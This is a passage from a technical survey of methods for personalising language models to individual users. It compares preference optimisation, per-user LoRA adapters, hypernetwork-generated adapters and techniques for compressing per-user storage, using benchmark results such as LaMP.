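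With six simulated users who had clearer tastes, P-DPO beat unpersonalised models about 90 per cent of the time. It beat the base model 70 per cent of the time when that model's prompt stated the user's true preference. On PRISM, P-DPO won 62 to 66 per cent of comparisons against ordinary DPO, but there were only 76 comparisons, and GPT-4o played the participants. A later trial with 530 of the real participants found only a marginal gain over pooled training.

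P-DPO barely lengthens a request, but a new user gets the generic soft prompt until the developer fits a personal one. FSPO can use a new user's comparisons immediately.

### Training on a million simulated histories

In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1.3 million preference examples, over 90 per cent of them from Reddit. The posts were anonymous, so the researchers could not follow one person from thread to thread. Instead, they had a language model rate comments on 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness, then grouped comments with similar ratings and treated each group as the history of one imaginary user.

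Llama-3.1-8B was trained in two ways. The direct version reads the history in its prompt and learns by DPO. The bridged version first marks each of the 90 dimensions as positive, negative or neutral, then turns the non-neutral ones into a short description and uses it to respond. The table shows how often each model favoured the preferred response more strongly than the original Llama did.

| Test | Direct, 7% of data | Direct, all data | Bridged, 7% of data | Bridged, all data |
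|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data | 70.9% | 75.2% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| PRISM | 76.7% | 68.2% | 52.4% | 55.9% |
| P-Soups (simulated users) | 76.5% | 63.3% | 76.6% | 81.7% |

More data made the direct version worse on both outside benchmarks but improved the bridged version. A very large simulated population therefore seems to help with unfamiliar users only if the model has to state a user's preference before using it. Even then, the gain for new kinds of taste was small. After further training on humour and pragmatism, which were not among the 90 dimensions, accuracy was 53.7 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent for a model not trained on the large dataset.

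When the researchers gave the bridged version the true preference directions, its accuracy on their own data rose from 71.1 to 91.4 per cent, and they concluded that inferring preferences is the main bottleneck. The 91.4 per cent figure is inflated, because the true directions came from comparing the same two responses the model then had to rank. Given only a history of comments or choices, both versions scored 58 to 60 per cent.

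Which version did better also depended on whether the models were ranking responses or writing them. On PRISM, the direct version ranked responses far better than the bridged version, scoring 76.7 per cent against 52.4. But when GPT-4 compared the responses they wrote, the bridged version won 72 per cent of the decided cases.

### Good rankings, unchanged outputs

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this mismatch in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They retrained several personalised reward models, including PReF, LoRe and VPL, and used them for guided decoding. They measured policy accuracy, which is how often the full decoding score, including the base model's probabilities, ranks the user's preferred response above the rejected one.

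Reward accuracy only weakly predicted policy accuracy. Kendall's τ is 1 when two measures rank the methods in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Between reward accuracy and policy accuracy, it was 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit summaries, depending on the size of the base model, and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. On the summaries, LoRe scored about 82 per cent on both measures, but a simpler method with 78 per cent reward accuracy had a policy accuracy of 53 per cent, below the base model with no reward.

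Policy accuracy still concerns existing responses. To test newly generated ones, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which the model writes a title for a researcher's abstract. ROUGE-1 scores the title from 0 to 100 by its single-word overlap with the researcher's own title.

| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5B model | ROUGE-1, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | n/a | 40.3 | 45.5 |
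| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 35.1 | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 40.9 | 45.8 |
| Eight random comparisons in the prompt | n/a | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| Eight retrieved comparisons in the prompt | n/a | 40.0 | 48.9 |

The pooled reward and LoRe differed by 19 points in accuracy but produced equally good titles, which suggests that neither reward influenced the output much. Retrieved comparisons beat the best personalised reward by about 3 points with the 7-billion-weight model and by 1.7 points with the 3-billion-weight model. The retrieved comparisons did worse than that reward with the two smaller models, which were apparently less able to use the examples.

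The result comes from one kind of text, and similar abstracts share technical terms, so retrieval may have supplied words on the right topic as well as the author's style. The study did not test best-of-N. It also provides little evidence about how P-DPO performs with large models, because the P-DPO scores are identical at all four model sizes, as if they came from a single model.

### Why ranking well is not enough

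Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two rewards is higher, while guided decoding also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the base model gives "Certainly" seven times the probability of a direct opening, a log-probability gap of about 2, and the user's reward is 0.1 higher for the direct opening. With λ at 1, the response still starts with "Certainly". Multiplying every reward by 30 leaves all rankings unchanged but reverses this choice, and may also make the reward override grammar and sense elsewhere.

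The reward model also learned from finished responses, but guided decoding uses it to score partial ones. A preference for brevity, for example, concerns the whole response, so the model has little basis for choosing the fifth word. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GenARM, a reward model built to score individual tokens, did no better in the tests by Rezk and colleagues.

Generation also exposes a reward model's mistakes, because decoding searches many possible texts for the highest-scoring one, whereas a ranking test compares two sensible responses. When Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to score the output it had guided, GenARM's scored the guided titles above unguided ones in at least 99.8 per cent of cases. At 7 billion weights, though, the guided titles overlapped slightly less with the authors' own titles than the unguided ones did.

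### What to measure

A builder should evaluate the text that the whole system produces, using the model size and response time planned for release. If users write or edit their own final versions, the builder can compare those versions with the system's responses to the same held-out tasks. Word overlap is a crude measure of similarity, so users should also choose between outputs without knowing which system produced each one. The builder should never evaluate outputs with the same reward that steered them.

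An evaluation of personalised decoding should include comparisons with the unpersonalised model, the same decoding method with a reward pooled across users, and a prompt with retrieved examples. Rezk and colleagues recommend prompting with retrieved examples as the default for models of 3 billion weights or more. Running the system with another user's data is also a useful test. If the outputs are just as good for the original user, the system has improved the model in general but has not personalised it.

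## Training or generating an adapter for each user

### When an adapter is worth having

Retrieved examples are a good default for larger models, but the system has to process them again at every request, and small models use them poorly. A private adapter stores the same information in weights, so it takes up no space in the prompt. But the developer has to run extra computation for each user, and nobody can read an adapter to check what it has learned.

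Adapters suit lasting habits. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, distinguishes a user's long-term traits from the needs of a single request. For example, an adapter can learn that a user always writes to friends in dialect and to colleagues in formal English, but the details of one party invitation belong in the prompt.

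The case for a per-user adapter is stronger when the user has a long history, because there is more data to train on and a prompt containing that history takes more computation. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, put each user's whole history, up to 32,000 tokens, in the prompt of a 7-billion-weight model. A request took 462 milliseconds on average, compared with 36 with a private LoRA and 32 with no personalisation. Adapters are especially attractive on phones, because phones run small models and their users expect quick replies. For someone with ten short interactions and a large hosted model, putting the history in the prompt is usually enough.

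### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, introduced the standard procedure, One PEFT per User (OPPU). PEFT, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, covers LoRA and other methods that train a small set of weights. OPPU has four steps:

1. Train a shared LoRA for the task on other people's data and add it to the base model's weights.
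2. Attach a private LoRA for the user and freeze everything else.
3. Train the private LoRA on the user's history, with each past request as the input and the user's own label or text as the target. If the history is only text, such as old tweets, train the model to predict each next token.
4. Load the private LoRA whenever that user sends a request, with or without retrieved examples in the prompt.

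A weight matrix W₀ therefore becomes

W₀ + BA + B_uA_u,

where BA is the shared LoRA and B_uA_u belongs to user u.

Without the shared LoRA, the private one has to learn the task itself from one person's data. The 2025 paper trained private LoRAs this way as a baseline, and on two tasks they did worse than the unmodified model. ROUGE-1, the word-overlap score, fell from 37.6 to 35.3 for tweets and from 28.3 to 20.8 for Reddit posts. In the original OPPU experiments, which included the shared step, private LoRAs improved on the shared one in all seven tasks. The users in those experiments also had much longer histories, so the shared step may not explain the whole difference.

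### The LaMP tasks

Most results for private adapters come from LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. The table lists its seven public tasks with OPPU's results on Llama 2 7B. Each task was tested on the 100 users with the longest histories, which averaged from 56 to 960 items depending on the task.

| What the model must match | Shared LoRA only | Private LoRA | Four retrieved items | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
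| Which of two papers a researcher cited (accuracy) | 65.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| The category of a journalist's article (accuracy) | 78.7% | 81.0% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| The tag a user gave a film (accuracy) | 47.8% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| The stars a user gave a product (average error) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| A journalist's headline (ROUGE-1) | 18.6 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| A researcher's title (ROUGE-1) | 47.6 | 51.9 | 49.9 | 52.6 |
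| A user's tweet (ROUGE-1) | 52.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 58.1 |

Retrieving four items did better than the private LoRA on five of the seven tasks, and combining the two was best on six. An adapter is therefore better treated as an addition to retrieval than a replacement.

The adapter was more useful when nothing in the history resembled the request. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the 100 past items least similar to each request. On researchers' paper titles, retrieving one item then scored 47.5, no better than the shared LoRA, while the private LoRA scored 49.3. The private LoRA's score on citations did not drop.

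LaMP and its successor LongLaMP, which adds abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, test whether a model can reproduce labels and writing from the user's past. They contain no conversations and no choices between two responses. A journalist might prefer the model's headline to the one that ran, but the difference would still count as an error. Each user also appears in only one task, so the results can't show whether an adapter trained on someone's reviews would help with that person's emails.

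### Training settings and overfitting

A rank-8 LoRA on two matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers has about 4.2 million weights. In the film task, the average user supplied 56 tags of two tokens each, or about 111 tokens. An adapter of that size could easily memorise them, so training has to be brief, with small updates. The table compares OPPU's settings with those of the private LoRAs that Augenstein and colleagues trained as a baseline.

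| Setting | OPPU | Google's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Gemma, 1 or 2 billion weights |
| Rank | 8 | 4 or 32 |
| Matrices adapted | Query and value | Attention matrices |
| Examples per user | 56 to 960 on average | 8 |
| Training | 2 or 3 passes | 2 steps of 4 examples |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

The query and value matrices belong to the attention part of each layer, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. OPPU also penalises large weights. In the film task, it makes three passes over each user's data in batches of four, or about 42 updates per user. Depending on the task, training 100 adapters one after another took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on a server with three A6000 graphics cards, or roughly 7 seconds to 7 minutes per adapter.

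Raising the rank doesn't reliably help. When Google's researchers raised it from 4 to 32 on Amazon reviews with the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3, the shared LoRA improved by 0.35 ROUGE-1 points, but the extra gain from private training shrank from 0.21 to 0.10. But a low rank can be too restrictive. *PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that OPPU's scores dropped at low ranks, although a private rank of about 4 was enough once each user could also adjust the shared LoRA.

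The newest part of a user's history should be held out for testing, because the adapter will have to handle future requests. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits each history chronologically into 80 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing, and retrieves examples only from the training part. OPPU is stricter and retrieves only items older than the one it is training on. If retrieval can return the target itself, the model learns to copy it from the prompt.

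If a user has 20 past items, holding out 10 per cent gives only two examples, too few to choose a learning rate. The developer can instead choose the settings on other users and apply them to everyone, as Google did with the learning rate. The developer then uses the user's held-out items only to check whether the private LoRA beats the shared one. If it doesn't, the system should keep using the shared one.

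When an adapter overfits, its loss usually keeps falling on the training items while rising on the newest, held-out items. The adapter may also insert names and phrases from the user's history into responses to unrelated requests, or follow ordinary instructions less well. Two training runs that differ only in the order of the examples may produce noticeably different styles. The simplest remedy is to train for fewer steps, followed by using a lower learning rate or a stronger penalty.

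### Starting from compatible users

When a user has given only a few examples, the result depends heavily on where training starts. OPPU starts everyone from the same shared LoRA, which is a poor compromise if users want opposite things. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, October 2026) instead learns a separate starting point for each group of compatible users. Its method, Approximate Pareto Optimality (APO), trains an aligner, a lightweight module that adjusts a language model's responses.

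APO assumes that users share a set of objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty, but weigh them differently. User i gives objective j a weight λ_ij, and the user's weights sum to one. A DPO loss l_ij, computed on the user's own comparisons, measures how poorly the aligner serves that objective. Training is meant to equalize the weighted losses λ_ij × l_ij, so an objective with a larger weight needs a smaller loss.

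To form groups, APO sorts each user's weighted losses from largest to smallest and puts users with the same order together. It then splits these groups by comparing adjustment vectors. For m objectives, the entry for objective j is

a_j = λ_j × (log(m s_j) − Σ_k s_k log(m s_k)),

where s_j is the objective's share of the user's total weighted loss. A positive entry means that the objective needs more attention than it is getting.

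Suppose Ana weights brevity at 0.8 and detail at 0.2, Ben does the reverse, and all their losses are equal. Ana's vector is (0.22, −0.22) and Ben's is (−0.22, 0.22). Updates that follow these vectors would cancel out when averaged, so Ana and Ben belong in different groups.

Within a group, training must not worsen a user's worst-served objective, but it may slightly worsen the user's other objectives. Training then simulates adapting to a new user. Each member adapts the group's starting point on a few of their own examples, and a server uses the resulting updates to improve that starting point. MRM, described earlier, uses the same idea for preference weights, but with one starting point for everyone. For a new user, APO takes the matching group's starting point and trains it on 20 examples.

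In a test of Llama 3.2 3B with 15 users and 20 examples per user, collaborative starting points raised the hypervolume from 0.728 to 0.820. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores the trained models match or beat, here for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The baseline was training from random weights, so the gain shows the value of sharing data rather than of grouping users. Most people want all three qualities, so they are a weak test of personal taste.

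APO also requires each user's weights. If the aligner starts out identical to the DPO reference model, every loss equals log 2, so the groups depend only on the weights. These weights could be estimated from comparisons, as in the earlier sections.

### Choosing pairs when nobody has labelled any

Even users with long histories may have only their own texts and no comparisons. DPO can treat the user's text as the preferred response and a sample from the base model as the rejected one, but Jin and colleagues found that this often did worse than ordinary supervised training. This is probably because the two texts are too easy to tell apart, so the model learns little about the user. Their October 2026 method, GAP-DPO, instead selects pairs from the model's own responses.

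Let q(y) be the similarity between response y and the text the user really wrote, here measured by ROUGE. The question is whether a DPO update on responses a and b will also raise the average q. Write g_a and g_b for the gradients of log π(a) and log π(b) with respect to the model's weights. Two sampled responses give a rough estimate of the direction that raises average similarity fastest:

q_a g_a + q_b g_b.

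DPO moves the weights in the direction

β σ(−z) (g_a − g_b),

where z is β times the DPO log-ratio gap, the margin by which training has already moved the model towards a. The dot product of the two directions is positive when the DPO update increases similarity. It equals

β σ(−z) × [q_a(|g_a|² − g_a·g_b) + q_b(g_a·g_b − |g_b|²)].

In very large models the gradients of two different responses tend to be nearly perpendicular and similar in length. If g_a·g_b is about zero and both squared lengths are about C, the expression reduces to

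C β × σ(−z) × (q_a − q_b).

The best pair therefore combines a large difference in similarity with a margin that is still small or wrong. For example, leaving out the constants, a pair with a similarity gap of 0.30 and z = 2 scores 0.30 × 0.12 = 0.036. A pair with a gap of 0.20 and z = −1 scores 0.20 × 0.73 = 0.146, so the system chooses it.

GAP-DPO starts from the shared task LoRA. It samples ten responses to each past prompt and picks the highest-scoring pair, using z from an earlier or auxiliary model. It then runs ordinary DPO for five passes. Selecting new pairs after each pass did not clearly help. The table gives ROUGE-1 on the histories of the 50 most active users for each task.

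| Method | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared LoRA | 36.7 | 44.1 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| OPPU | 37.5 | 46.0 | 22.7 | 33.9 |
| DPO, user's text against a base-model sample | 24.9 | 32.7 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| Pairs with the largest similarity gap | 44.8 | 49.6 | 25.1 | 38.3 |
| GAP-DPO, gap × σ(−z) | 44.8 | 49.9 | 26.4 | 38.6 |

The similarity gap alone accounts for nearly all the improvement, so a developer could start with that simpler rule. The method selected its training pairs by ROUGE, which favours it in a test scored by ROUGE. Its scores on METEOR, another measure of overlap with the user's text, were also higher than OPPU's on all four tasks, but plain DPO scored higher on book reviews.

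OPPU trained a separate LoRA for each user in this test, while the preference-based methods appear to have trained one model on all users' pairs. The results are therefore better evidence for the rule for choosing pairs than for training private adapters on those pairs. A developer could apply the same rule to one user's history and train a private LoRA on the resulting pairs. That LoRA could also learn from the user's follow-up messages through the self-distillation described earlier.

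### Generating an adapter instead of training it

Training even a small LoRA requires more memory than running the model, and current phones have little to spare. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, avoids training a LoRA for each user. It is trained once, on other people's data, and then needs only a forward pass to generate a new user's LoRA.

Google's system of September 2026 reuses the language model already on the phone:

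1. The frozen model, with a small "embedder" LoRA attached, reads up to eight of the user's past examples. Averaging its output vectors gives a single user embedding.
2. For each A or B matrix in the new LoRA, a small two-layer network reduces the embedding to 16 numbers and expands them into the matrix.
3. The phone stores the finished LoRA and can delete the added parts of the hypernetwork.

Each generated matrix is in effect a mixture of 16 learned matrices, much as PReF describes a user's reward as a mixture of base reward functions. For Gemma 3 1B at rank 4, the hypernetwork adds 14.1 million weights to the phone's model. The generated LoRA has about 630,000 weights, which take up 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each.

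The embedder trains first, learning to give different users clearly different embeddings. The whole hypernetwork then trains on thousands of users. For each user, it generates a LoRA from one batch of examples, and the loss measures how well the model with that LoRA predicts a separate batch from that user.

Distillation from a teacher improved this training. The teacher is the same language model with a shared LoRA trained to use examples in the prompt. With the user's examples in its prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The hypernetwork learns to generate a LoRA with which the model matches those probabilities without the examples in its prompt, so the generated weights replace the examples.

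The table compares the approaches on LongLaMP's Amazon reviews, using Gemma 3 1B and rank-4 adapters. Compute and latency are the paper's rankings, not timings on a phone.

| Method | Compute per user | Latency per request | ROUGE-1 | Users with higher ROUGE-1 than shared LoRA | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared LoRA | None | Lowest | 33.06 | n/a | 2.883 |
| Examples in the prompt | Negligible | Highest | 32.57 | 37% | 2.841 |
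| Trained private LoRAs | Highest | Lowest | 33.27 | 60% | 2.878 |
| Generated LoRAs | Low | Lowest | 34.08 | 77% | 2.885 |

Generated LoRAs had the highest ROUGE-1, but personalisation improved the score much less than learning the task did. The base model scored 23.12 without any LoRA. The shared LoRA added about ten points, and the generated LoRAs added a further point.

That point depends on the user's own data. When the researchers gave each user a LoRA generated from someone else's examples, the score fell to 31.93, below the shared LoRA's. The trained LoRAs were a weak baseline, however, because each had only eight examples and two small training steps. Adam, the training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so each weight ended up only about 0.0002 from its value in the shared LoRA. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge the disadvantage but consider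 eight examples realistic for a phone.

### Why the two measures disagree

Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token of the user's real review, so lower is better. The generated LoRAs were slightly worse than the shared one and improved cross-entropy for only 40 per cent of users. Trained private LoRAs improved it for all users, though by tiny amounts. Putting examples in the prompt gave the best cross-entropy, with the real tokens getting about 4.5 per cent more probability on average than they did with the generated LoRAs.

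Cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts each token given the user's real preceding words. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a whole sampled text shares with the user's real text, regardless of order. A model can therefore use more of the right words overall and still be worse at predicting the next one.

Distillation seems to cause much of the gap. Another version replaced it with a penalty on the 16 numbers, which encouraged the hypernetwork to use fewer of the learned matrices. ROUGE-1 was almost the same, at 34.03, while cross-entropy improved to 2.853 and was better than the shared LoRA's for 98 per cent of users. It is odd that cross-entropy improved without distillation, because the teacher had the best cross-entropy. On Reddit posts, the penalty again gave better cross-entropy, but distillation gave higher ROUGE-1 (27.70 against 27.10).

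Generated LoRAs had the highest ROUGE-1 score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset, model and rank. The exception was researchers' titles with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma at rank 32, where trained private LoRAs scored 44.18 and generated ones 44.16. Titles were hard to personalise by any method, and generated LoRAs improved them for only 51 to 55 per cent of users.

### Profile-to-PEFT

Profile-to-PEFT (P2P), from a 2025 paper by Tan, Zhang and colleagues, is a hypernetwork for larger models. A language model writes a summary of the user's habits, and the system adds two past items relevant to the current request. A separate, frozen embedding model turns this text into a vector. One network then generates every matrix of a rank-8 LoRA from this vector and extra inputs that identify the matrix's layer and module. Google's system instead uses a small network for each matrix and also trains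 its embedding model.

With Qwen2.5-7B, generating a LoRA took 0.57 seconds per user, compared with 20.4 seconds to train one. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, so the method saves time overall only after about 1,450 users. As described, the LoRA depends on the current request because the profile includes items retrieved for it. Without those items, the system could store one LoRA per user, but classification accuracy on unfamiliar users would fall by about two points.

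The table gives averages over three LaMP classification tasks and six writing tasks. The times are per request.

| Method | Accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 50.5% | 28.7 | 32 ms |
| Profile and retrieved items in the prompt | 56.5% | 31.2 | 67 ms |
| Whole history in the prompt | 57.5% | 31.0 | 462 ms |
| Private LoRAs, no shared step | 56.8% | 30.1 | 36 ms |
| P2P | 58.0% | 32.2 | 40 ms |

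P2P's clearest advantage is that it performs as well as a prompt containing the user's whole history, in a fraction of the time. Its lead over trained LoRAs is harder to interpret, because those LoRAs started from scratch, while the hypernetwork had learned the tasks from thousands of other users. Even so, the trained LoRAs did better on news categories (78.1 per cent against 71.6), product ratings, headlines and abstracts. On two datasets of more open-ended writing, where GPT-4o rated personalisation from 1 to 5, P2P beat the baselines but averaged only 2.2 and 2.0.

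Some of P2P's gain may not be specific to the user. On users chosen to be unlike those in the training data, accuracy was 58.1 per cent with the user's own profile and 57.0 with a random user's. A control with shuffled profiles scored 53.5, close to the unpersonalised model's 53.2. The two controls give conflicting evidence about how much the profile's content matters.

*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates only a short vector that rescales a shared LoRA. This did particularly well with a single example. All these methods depend on what the training users have in common with the new user. For P2P, increasing the variety of training users raised the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from about 0.51 to 0.56 on unfamiliar users, while adding users of the same kinds made little difference. Google's researchers expect a user with very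 unusual habits to gain little from a generated LoRA and think only private training is likely to help. A developer could give such a user a generated LoRA at first and train it further once their history is long enough.

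## Reducing what is stored for each user

Storage for a million users can range from megabytes to petabytes, depending on what the system keeps for each person. The estimates below are for a base model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, with each number stored in two bytes.

| Kept for each user | Numbers | Size per user | One million users | Shared parameters |
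|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 7 billion | 14 gigabytes | 14 petabytes | None |
| Rank-8 LoRA on two matrices per layer | 4,194,304 | 8.4 megabytes | 8.4 terabytes | 13 megabytes |
| Soft prompt of 8 vectors | 32,768 | 66 kilobytes | 66 gigabytes | 410 megabytes |
| Code of 8 numbers | 8 | 16 bytes | 16 megabytes | 151 megabytes |

Every row except the first also needs one 14-gigabyte copy of the base model. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) gives the shared parameter counts for the LoRA and the eight-number code, and *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the count for the soft prompt. With eight numbers per user, the base model accounts for about 99 per cent of the total storage.

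The 8.4 terabytes of rank-8 adapters fit on a single large hard disk, so disk space alone is a weak reason to shrink them. Disk space matters more for larger adapters. A rank-64 LoRA on all seven matrices in each layer of Mistral 7B has about 168 million numbers, so storing one for each of a million users takes 336 terabytes. Smaller adapters also load faster when a request arrives.

A developer can train ordinary model variants and compress them afterwards, which also works for variants that already exist, or train only a small set of parameters for each user from the start. These small sets can take far less space, but most of them depend on shared parameters learned from other people's data.

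### Fewer bits for each number

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. At 4 bits instead of 16, the rank-8 LoRA shrinks from 8.4 to about 2.1 megabytes.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, used a single bit for each weight of a fully tuned model. For each weight matrix, let Δ be the tuned weights minus the base weights. BitDelta replaces Δ with

α × sign(Δ),

where α is one number for the whole matrix. Setting α to the average absolute difference minimises the squared error. For example, differences of 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.02 give α = 0.02, and BitDelta stores them as 0.02, −0.02, 0.02 and −0.02. It then adjusts the α values until the compressed model's output scores match the tuned model's as closely as possible on 800 short samples of web text.

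With Llama 2 7B Chat, compressing the differences between the tuned and base weights lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 22.7 to 20.2 per cent. A rank-16 approximation of the same differences scored 5.1 per cent, below the base model's 13.6 per cent. Full tuning changes the weights in too many directions for a low-rank approximation, but the changes remain useful when stored at much lower precision.

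One bit per weight still takes about 0.9 gigabytes per user, roughly 100 times the size of the rank-8 LoRA. BitDelta therefore suits a few dozen fully tuned models, perhaps one for each group of users, rather than one for each of a million users. Liu and colleagues tested general chat models, so their results don't show whether compression would preserve small differences in style between users.

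### One set of directions for many adapters

Adapters for the same base model may change it in similar ways, and a system can store what they have in common once. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, approximate each adapter's update by

B_iA_i ≈ UΣ_iVᵀ.

All adapters share two thin matrices, U and V, with r columns each, and adapter i stores only an r-by-r core Σ_i. An algorithm chooses U, V and the cores to minimise the total squared error. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 64, each core has 4,096 numbers, one-sixteenth as many as a rank-8 LoRA.

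The approximation is exact only if r is at least the number of independent directions that the adapters use together. Training is noisy, so separately trained adapters almost never share a direction exactly. 512 adapters of rank 8 would therefore use all 4,096 directions, and an exact core would be as large as the original weight matrix.

Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues also showed that, for n adapters of equal size that have nothing in common, the approximation can keep at most r²/n of their total squared size, which is 0.4 per cent for a million adapters with r = 64. Real adapters overlap more. The system can also sort them into clusters and give each cluster its own U and V, which helped substantially in tests with 100 or more adapters.

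In tests with adapters for different tasks, compression with a reconstruction error of around 60 per cent did not worsen the results and sometimes slightly improved them. The researchers suggest that strong compression partly averages the adapters, which can help when tasks need similar skills. With personal adapters, this averaging could remove the differences between users while leaving average scores high.

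### Keeping the strongest directions

Li and Voigt (2026), in *LoRAForge*, compress each adapter without a shared basis. Singular value decomposition writes an update as a sum of rank-1 pieces in order of strength:

σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Keeping the first k pieces gives the best rank-k approximation. The energy of a piece, σ², is its contribution to the squared size of the update. In the median matrix, 90 per cent of the energy was in 22 per cent of the pieces for adapters of a Qwen model and 28 per cent for adapters of a Llama model.

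LoRAForge sets one storage budget for the whole collection of adapters. It sorts the pieces of all adapters by energy per stored parameter and keeps those with the highest values until the budget is used up. It also sets a minimum rank for each matrix so that none is removed entirely. The table shows the change in score, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the budget is one-twelfth of the original number of parameters.

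| Method | Average, 50 Qwen adapters | Worst Qwen adapter | Average, 35 Llama adapters | Worst Llama adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress then Serve, without clusters | −7.67 | −52.0 | −3.92 | −24.1 |
| Same fraction of rank for every matrix | −1.88 | −31.2 | −2.45 | −8.6 |
| LoRAForge, by energy | −0.80 | −19.0 | −1.20 | −7.5 |

LoRAForge kept about 7.7 per cent of the parameters and lost at most 1.2 points on average, but one adapter lost 19 points. These adapters perform tasks such as classification and translation. If each adapter belonged to a person, one user's model could become much worse even though the average loss was small.

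Ranking by energy also favours adapters that change the base model a lot. A user with a short history may have an adapter with small weights, because training took few steps. That adapter would then keep the fewest directions. A developer could try scaling every adapter to the same total energy before ranking the directions.

Adapters with lower ranks can't be compressed as much. Li and Voigt's adapters had ranks of 16 to 128. LoRAForge keeps at least one direction per matrix, so it can shrink a rank-8 LoRA at most eightfold, to about 1 megabyte.

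### Smaller adapters from the start

VeRA, which Kopiczko and colleagues introduced in 2024, fills the two LoRA matrices with random numbers, freezes them and shares them among all users. Training changes only two lists of scaling factors, b and d, so the update is

diag(b) B diag(d) A.

With an inner dimension of 1,024, each 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 5,120 numbers. For the two matrices per layer in the budget, that comes to about 660 kilobytes per user, a thirteenth of the size of the rank-8 LoRA.

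Random matrices contain nothing learned from earlier data, so the scaling factors have to do all the work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, proposed SALT, which gives users a trained starting point instead. The provider trains a rank-16 LoRA, called a centroid, on public data from one domain, such as mathematics. Each user then trains a private residual of rank 1 or 2 on top of it:

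W + γW̄ + δ_u,

where W̄ is the centroid, γ sets its strength and δ_u is the residual. While training the centroid, the provider also trains an adapter for each public task. A penalty of one minus the cosine similarity pulls these adapters and the centroid together, so that a small correction is more likely to be enough for a new task. In the layout of the budget, a rank-2 residual takes 2.1 megabytes.

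With Mistral 7B, SALT at rank 2 scored 57.8 per cent on GSM8K. An ordinary LoRA scored 50.8 per cent at rank 2 and 53.9 per cent at rank 16, and VeRA scored 40.5 per cent. Part of SALT's advantage comes from the additional public data. On short Python tasks, SALT at rank 2 scored 27.8 per cent, slightly below the 28.75 per cent for an ordinary rank-2 LoRA trained on the pooled public data. The tests covered only mathematics and code, so they do not show whether a domain such as email would give personal adapters an equally useful starting point.

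In PLUME, Li and colleagues train a shared LoRA, BA, on users' own data and insert a small square matrix c_u for each user, which gives the update B c_u A. This has the same form as UΣ_iVᵀ in Compress then Serve, but PLUME fits c_u directly to the user's texts instead of to a finished adapter. Each user also has a rank-4 residual in each layer for what the shared LoRA does not cover. The smaller version, PLUME-s, replaces these residuals with one rank-8 residual for all layers and a rank-1 residual for each layer.

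PLUME-s needs 3.7 million numbers per user, about 2 per cent of the 168 million in the rank-64 OPPU adapter. It performed about as well as OPPU on most tasks, with a ROUGE-1 of 41.2 against 41.5 on abstracts and 51.8 against 51.5 on researchers' titles. But the large saving depends on the size of the OPPU adapter, since 3.7 million is only 12 per cent less than the rank-8 LoRA in the budget. Removing either kind of private residual from PLUME-s hurt performance more than removing c_u, which suggests that users need some directions of their own.

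Per-Pcs, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024, assembles a new user's adapter from pieces of other people's. The developer trains private adapters for selected users and cuts them into reusable parts. The system then chooses parts that suit the new user's history, without training anything for that user. In tests by Sui and colleagues, Per-Pcs tagged 50.3 per cent of films correctly, compared with 47.0 per cent for a shared LoRA and 61.9 per cent for private LoRAs.

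Two estimates of Per-Pcs's storage differ about twentyfold. Sui and colleagues assume that the system keeps every assembled adapter, which would take 18 gigabytes for 1,024 users. Cao and colleagues' figures imply about 0.9 gigabytes for 1,000 users, roughly the size of the shared pool of parts. The lower figure is realistic if the system keeps only a list of each user's parts, but then it has to rebuild a user's adapter before using it.

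### A soft prompt supported by the user's history

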